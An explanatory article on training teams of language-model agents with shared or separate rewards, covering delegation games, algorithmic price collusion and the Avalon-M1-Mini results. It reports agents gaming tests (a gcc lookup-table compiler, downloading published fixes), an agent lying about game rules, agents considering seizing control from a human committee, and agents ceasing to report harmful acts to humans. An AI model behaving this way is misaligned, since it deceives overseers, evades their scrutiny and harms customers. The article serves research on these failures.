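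The separate adapters mattered most in Clean Up, where some agents have to clean while others eat. All seven agents behaved alike when they shared an adapter. With separate adapters, three specialised in eating and three in cleaning, while the seventh barely moved, though Mao and Perrault checked these roles in only one training run. In Avalon-M1-Mini, one set of weights was enough for many roles, probably because the chief gave each specialist a different job description, whereas the agents in Clean Up had no assigned roles.

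In Overcooked, the cooks scored well while cooperating very little. Each could reach everything needed to make soup, and they never passed each other anything. One cook spent about 69% of its choices loading onions and also handled the later stages, while its partner waited 72% of the time. A team reward allows this because the algorithm reinforces the partner's waiting whenever the other cook does well, much as with the lazy agents described earlier.

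The partner may not have been entirely idle. When Mao and Perrault tested the cooks alone, one delivered four soups and the other two, while together they delivered more than six. The second cook had therefore learned the whole job and may have added to the total, though neither cook needed the other to deliver soup.

A different kitchen did require cooperation. One cook had the ingredients, while the other had the pots and the serving window, so they had to pass onions across a counter. Trained pairs delivered 7.6 soups on average, and a cook alone delivered none.

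In Commons Harvest, training raised the team score from 77 to 98 apples in a separate test, but the score did not show a larger change in how many patches survived. Untrained agents had stripped all six patches by about step 200, while trained agents kept two or three alive until the end, at step 400. About two agents harvested while the others waited. Waiting helped here because it let the apples grow back, whereas in the first kitchen it wasted a cook's time. Neither the score nor the amount of activity can distinguish useful waiting from wasted time. Removing an agent and measuring the change in the total comes closer, and difference rewards are based on this comparison.

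### When each model has its own reward

All these teams had one score to maximise. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instead trained pairs of language models whose interests partly conflicted. They tested whether models that start with human-like ideas about fairness would keep cooperating when each was trained on its own reward.

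In the game Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each sends one message to the other, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets coins in proportion to its request. Both see the hands and requests before the next round, so an agent can respond to a lie or a greedy request.

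If both agents always ask for everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 a round. If they tell the truth and let the agent who values the coins more take them all, each averages 50, because each holds the winning hand about equally often. In a single round, however, an agent always does better by asking for everything.

Every model family the researchers tried became greedy when each model trained on its own reward, in this game and two others, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins anyway. Training each agent on the sum of both rewards (an own share of one-half) solved the problem as long as both agents had trained that way. The table gives average rewards per round for each kind of agent.

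| Agent trained on | With another of its own kind | With an agent trained on its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 (partner 50.6) |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 (partner 30.0) |

The agents trained on the sum of the agents' rewards earned almost the maximum with each other, but greedy partners exploited them. An agent trained this way earns less with a greedy partner than another greedy agent would, so the training is risky for an owner who can't choose the agent's partners.

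The third method, Advantage Alignment, makes the weight on a partner's success depend on how well the agent has been doing. If $A_t^1$ and $A_t^2$ are the agent's and its partner's advantages at step $t$, the agent learns from

$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1\Big)A_t^2$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The bracket adds up the agent's earlier advantages, counting recent ones more. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the last round went better than expected by 1, and earlier ones as expected, the partner's advantage gets a weight of 0.81, so the agent learns to do things that help its partner. If the last round went worse than expected by 1, the weight is −0.81, and it learns to do things that hurt its partner. Over many games, this teaches the agent to return both generosity and greed.

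A fixed own share can't produce this pattern, because it gives the partner's reward the same weight however the partner behaves. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated somewhat less well with each other than agents trained on the sum of rewards, but lost little to greedy partners. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to their partners' 37.1.

The researchers then trained new selfish agents against opponents that no longer learned. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI set to think only briefly, the new agent learned to cheat. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model accepted this. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, cheating didn't help, and the new agent learned to cooperate.

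In two of eight training runs with this method, the agents still ended up greedy. With a different model family and the same settings, all three runs broke down and produced garbled text. During training, each agent's algorithm also needs access to the other agent's advantages, which separate owners may not want to reveal, but a trained agent needs only its own observations.

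## Whether cooperation learned under a shared reward reaches outsiders

Avalon-M1-Mini's shared reward gave its agents an incentive to help their teammates. It gave them no comparable incentive to help the person who set the task, except where that raised the score, or anyone else their work affected. People use "alignment" both for agents sharing goals with one another and for agents sharing the goals of their users or the public, but either can be true without the other.

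### Agreeing with each other and with their principals

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a separate measure for each relationship. In a delegation game, each person (a "principal") hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents play on their principals' behalf. Each outcome has two sets of payoffs: the rewards the agents pursue and the benefits their principals get.

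Individual alignment compares an agent's reward with its principal's payoff across all possible outcomes. Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change anyone's preferences, so Sourbut and colleagues first subtract the average and rescale. In the version they use for their experiments, the measure depends only on the correlation $\rho_i$ between the two sets of numbers:

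$$IA_i = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_i}{2}}$$

It is 1 if agent and principal have the same preferences, 0 if they have opposite ones, and 0.29 if the two are uncorrelated.

Collective alignment compares each agent's reward with the total for all the agents:

$$CA = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\,\lVert \mu - \nu_i \rVert$$

Here $m_i$ is the size of agent $i$'s centred reward (its reward minus the average), measured as the square root of the sum of squares over all outcomes, and $\nu_i$ is the centred reward divided by $m_i$. For the group, $\mu$ is the sum of all the centred rewards divided by the sum of their sizes. Agents with a team reward have a collective alignment of 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, collective alignment is 0.08 if both players are selfish and 0.57 at an own share of 0.6, the game's self-interest level. So players can have good reason to cooperate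 even when their interests are well short of full agreement.

Sourbut and colleagues measure ability separately. An agent's individual capability is how close it comes to its best response to what the others do. For agents that respond perfectly, collective capability is 0 if the group does no better than its worst Nash equilibrium and 1 if it reaches the highest possible total.

Suppose two companies each assign an agent to a joint software project. Each agent can write either real code or code that merely passes the tests, and the two halves fit together only if both agents make the same choice. The agents' team reward is the test score.

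| What the agents write | Each agent's reward | Each company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both write real code | 4 | 4 |
| One writes real code, the other doesn't | 0 | 0 |
| Both write code just for the tests | 5 | 1 |

The agents have identical rewards, so collective alignment is 1, but individual alignment is only 0.58. The agents do best when both write for the tests, which leaves each company with 1 instead of 4. Both writing real code is also an equilibrium, so less coordinated agents, with a collective capability of 0.64, might keep writing real code. If their collective capability rises to 1, they switch to writing for the tests, and the companies lose three-quarters of their payoff.

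Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the principals can fall short of their best average payoff. The limit is the sum of the misalignment between each agent and its principal, the losses from agents' mistakes and poor cooperation, and a remainder that is zero when the agents' interests fully agree. In the software example, the misalignment part alone allows a loss of 5.5, which is more than the companies could lose, so the limit guarantees nothing. In the researchers' experiments with small random games, the principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures, and more with alignment than with capability.

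If all four measures are perfect, the principals lose nothing. But if the agents' interests don't fully agree, perfect individual alignment and perfect capabilities don't guarantee the best total for the principals. Suppose plan A brings the first company 1 and the second company nothing, while plan B brings the first company nothing and the second company 5. If the first agent's reward is ten times its company's payoff and the second agent's reward equals its company's payoff, the agents' total is 10 under plan A and 5 under plan B. They choose plan A, although each agent has exactly its own company's preferences and plan B has the higher total for the companies.

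Avalon-M1-Mini's training produced a real case much like the software example. Zarov and colleagues asked teams to write a C compiler from scratch and scored them on whether it handled test programs correctly. The sandbox also contained an existing compiler, gcc. One agent ran gcc on the public test programs and stored the results in a table for its own compiler to look up. The environment renamed variables and changed the spacing to prevent this, but the table still matched all 518 altered programs. This compiler scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. Every agent on the team would have received credit for a compiler that failed on any new program a customer gave it. An agent working alone could have cheated in the same way, so the problem was what the score measured, not that the team shared it.

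Delegation games leave out anyone who has no agent. Sourbut and colleagues assume exactly one principal for each agent and suggest that later work relax this assumption. Under their definitions, two agents that serve their principals faithfully and cooperate well can get perfect scores even if they do so by overcharging customers.

### Games that Avalon-M1-Mini didn't train on

Zarov and colleagues tested whether the habits their model learned in teams carried over to new situations. They had groups of copies of the model play several games at ten points in training, from step 50 to step 200. They described the payoffs to the agents in words and did not train the model on these games. The shared reward could therefore affect the results only through habits the model had already learned.

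In a public goods game with several rounds, agents contributed on average 49% of their endowment at step 50, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150, then went back to about half by the end of training. At every stage of training, agents started each game generously. But from step 150 on, no agent contributed in the final round of 71% of games, up from 23% at step 100. When the agents could punish one another, they contributed 94% to 97% of their endowment throughout training.

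The Stag Hunt had eight players and three rounds. At least six players had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while choosing the hare guaranteed a player 4 tokens. The share of choices for the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts per game fell from 2.97 to 1.47. If each player had independently chosen the stag 56% of the time, only about 24% of hunts would have succeeded, but 49% did. The players' choices therefore tended to match, as one would expect if players stopped choosing the stag after seeing a hunt fail.

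The share of agents whose reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to nearly 100%. The agents did not become more openly selfish, as the share using the language of self-interest was 30% at step 50 and 18% to 25% near the end, a difference that could be due to chance. Their reasoning also grew from about 700 words each to about 1,100, and they coordinated less. All eight were copies of one model, so each was doubting partners that reasoned much as it did.

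The most direct evidence about outsiders comes from a game between two teams, in which training made the agents less hostile to the other team but no more generous to it. Each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, put them in a pool that benefited all eight agents, or spend them to harm the other team. Spending to harm the other team fell from 56% of tokens at step 50 to about 2% at steps 150 to 165, then rose to 10–12% from step 180 to the end. The agents instead kept more tokens and gave more to their own team. The pool for all eight agents never received more than 1%.

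Agents seemed to do better in other games. In a fishing game, they took between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the fish never ran out. But the researchers told them the quota, so they only had to follow a rule, whereas agents in Commons Harvest have to discover the need for restraint. In another game, a crew of eight was trapped underwater with enough air for six, so two had to leave and die. Enough agents left in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, the crew ran out of air in two of 30 runs because most of the agents chosen by lot declined to go and nobody else volunteered.

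Zarov and colleagues conclude that the agents' cooperation became more conditional. The agents still cooperated where others could enforce it or where it benefited them within the game, but they cooperated less where it depended on trust. This is roughly what one would expect if training taught the model to pursue its score in the current game, which favours cooperation within a team that shares a score but not necessarily elsewhere.

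### Refusing harmful acts and reporting them

Zarov and colleagues based their oversight scenarios on a July 2026 incident in which isolated AI agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none alerted a human. The scenarios tested separately whether agents would refuse to do something harmful and whether they would tell a person about it, with 30 runs of each at every stage tested.

In the first scenario, eight agents worked under a human committee and had the power to revoke its control. They could also report concerns to an independent inspector-general or petition the committee. At each stage, 88% to 98% of the agents considered in their reasoning whether to take control, but none of the 2,400 agents did. In the second, agents acting as engineers could sign a doctored safety report for a product with a known fire risk, or refuse and lose a bonus. At least 99% refused at every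 stage. In the third, other agents controlled by the experimenters urged the tested agents to join a cyberattack on a simulated model-hosting service to get credit for an unsolvable task, and none of the tested agents joined.

Their willingness to report these problems changed much more:

| Measure | Step 50 | Steps 165–170 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover: runs with a report or petition to humans | 100% | At most 7% | At most 7% |
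| Cyberattack: runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 0–3% | 0% |
| Safety report: engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |

In the takeover scenario, reports had almost disappeared by step 100. A run counted as reporting if any of its eight agents reported, so fewer than 1% of agents did so at that point if they acted independently. In the cyberattack scenario, reporting fell to 20% at step 100 and was close to zero from step 150. Reporting recovered only in the safety scenario, where it returned to 68% at step 190 before falling again. The difference in that scenario between steps 50 and 200 could be due to chance.

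Until late in training, nearly all the cyberattack runs contained an agent that considered alerting the evaluations team, even when no agent sent an alert. That share fell to 90% at step 186 and 70% at step 200. This late fall may be partly due to a change in the test, which came well after the collapse in reporting. Up to step 180, the agents urging the attack all ran on the model from step 150. From step 186, each new version of the model ran both those agents and the tested ones, so the pressure on the tested agents may have been different.

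### Possible reasons for the silence

Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. They suggest that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for telling anyone outside the team, but say their experiments don't isolate this cause. The recovery in the safety scenario is hard to explain this way, since reporting to a regulator earned nothing at step 190 either.

The time limit in training may also have contributed, because time spent on an action that didn't raise the score couldn't go to one that did. This would discourage an agent from reporting whether it worked alone or in a team. Zarov and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Agrawal and others, which found that single language-model agents report wrongdoing less often when tasks are more complex or when they have more alternatives to reporting. Sharing a reward may therefore not be the cause at all.

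If the group itself matters, each agent may be leaving it to another to report, which is how psychologists explain bystanders who fail to call for help. Running the same scenarios with one, two and eight agents would test this. Agents might also see less need to report when everyone has already refused. This could explain the takeover scenario, but not the cyberattack, where the others kept pressing for an attack.

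Without a matching model trained alone, we can't separate the effects of teamwork on reporting from those of reinforcement learning in general. The earliest test also came after 50 of the 200 steps, so the figures don't show how often the model reported problems before any reinforcement learning.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Keeping the agents' rewards separate doesn't necessarily protect outsiders. Suppose two shops buy an item for 4 and sell it to 100 customers, who all go to the cheaper shop or split evenly if the prices match. Each shop can charge 10 or 8.

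| Prices | Shops' profits | Total that customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 10 | 300, 300 | 1,000 |
| One charges 8, the other 10 | 400, 0 | 800 |
| Both charge 8 | 200, 200 | 800 |

For the shops, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging 10 means cooperating. If both charge 10 instead of 8, social welfare, which counts only the agents' rewards, rises from 400 to 600, and the extra 200 comes entirely from the customers. In a single round, selfish shops both charge 8, which protects the customers. Sharing profits would remove this protection. When a shop's own share is below 0.75, it no longer gains by undercutting a shop that charges 10, and below 0.5, charging 10 is best whatever the other shop does.

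But shops compete repeatedly, and selfish pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without sharing anything. The best-known demonstration, by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates it from experience. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), each program learned to cut its price when the other did, then slowly raise it again. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a threat that keeps each seller from undercutting.

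*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeats the experiment and disputes that interpretation. Prices again rose above the competitive level, and undercutting for a single period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. The researchers then calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against each trained partner and found that it would raise a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs were therefore not deterring each other from undercutting, but had never found a profitable way to do it. When the researchers paired programs from separate training runs and stopped them from learning further, coordination fell by 80%, so most of it depended on the particular partner.

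A better learner might therefore break these arrangements, but it would have no reason to do so if the sellers shared their profits equally. Other criticisms also concern the learning method. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes work in which Q-learning programs did not collude if they tried enough random prices, and other work in which collusion broke down when trained programs moved from simulation to the market. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices.

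High prices can also arise without Q-learning or threats. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies simpler programs that estimate how demand responds to price, then charge the price that the estimate suggests is most profitable. If their model of demand is wrong, they can end up charging more than competitive prices without learning to punish anyone. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a result in which only one of two sellers uses a learning program, and that program eventually does at least as well as any fixed price would have. If the other seller maximises its own revenue, prices can approach monopoly levels.

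There is also evidence from real markets. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* cites profit margins 9% to 28% higher at German petrol stations after they adopted pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that where two stations competed locally, margins rose if both adopted the software but not if only one did. This is consistent with the programs' interaction raising prices, although we can't tell from margins alone how the programs did it.

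The reason prices are high matters a great deal in law, though it matters less to customers than the price itself. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that coordinating prices without communication is generally lawful, and that US cases over pricing algorithms have so far involved an agreement between people. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote software to apply them. Sellers whose programs independently learned to charge the same prices might not have broken the law. A regulator that looks for programs that punish price cuts could also miss programs that keep prices high without doing so.

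### Putting outsiders into the reward

A designer can add columns to the sharing matrix for people who aren't agents. In the example with two shops, each program's reward could be the average of the two profits minus $v$ times the total that customers pay. If both shops charge 10, the reward is $300 - 1000v$. If one shop switches to 8, it is $200 - 800v$, so the price cut raises the reward when $v$ is above 0.5.

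At a customer weight of exactly 0.5, a dollar counts the same whether a shop or a customer has it, because averaging gives each shop's profit a weight of one-half. The programs then earn the same reward at either price, since every customer in the example buys at both and a higher price only moves money from customers to shops. In most markets some people stop buying when prices rise, so equal weights would favour the lower price. Someone still has to choose the customer weight, and a shop's owner has little reason to set it above zero.

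Measuring what outsiders get is also harder than counting sales. For most of Avalon-M1-Mini's tasks, the reward already included tests and grading rules that roughly measured what the user wanted. Zarov and colleagues spent much of the training run repairing these measures, making 305 fixes across 114 sets of environment code, but agents often found another way around them. In one coding environment, the researchers removed the published solutions from the project's history. In 24 of the next 66 attempts they checked, agents downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those attempts had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. If agents can find this many gaps in a software test, a number meant to represent the public's interests would probably have more.

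A designer could instead reward particular conduct, such as reporting a problem to a human. Zarov and colleagues intend to try this but had not done so by the time they published. Paying for every report would teach agents to report everything. If a correct report earns $b$ and a false alarm costs $c$, an agent gains by reporting when the probability of a real problem is above

$$\frac{c}{b+c}$$

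With a reward of 4 for a correct report and a penalty of 1 for an incorrect one, an agent should report anything it estimates is at least 20% likely to be a real problem. But training requires a way to tell which reports are correct, so the researchers would have to plant the problems themselves, and agents might learn to recognise only problems like those.

In 2026, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to strengthen broad traits such as honesty and fairness in a language model, and reported that the model's behaviour also improved in tests unlike its training. This is some reason to think that good conduct, like bad conduct, can generalise. The result doesn't show how such a model would behave after further training in a team on a shared score, the setting in which Avalon-M1-Mini's reporting declined.

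Rules and checks can also protect outsiders without changing the reward. Punishment kept Avalon-M1-Mini's public goods contributions high at every stage of training, although the players there were protecting their own common fund. *Learning to Charge More* describes a proposed statistical audit of pricing programs, in which a regulator would use the data a program collects to check whether its prices have a plausible innocent explanation. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* describes a proposal to add carefully chosen noise to the market data that sellers share, to disrupt coordination while keeping the data useful. Separating programs that have learned together disrupted the frozen programs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, but it looks less promising because programs that keep learning could settle on high prices again with their new partners.
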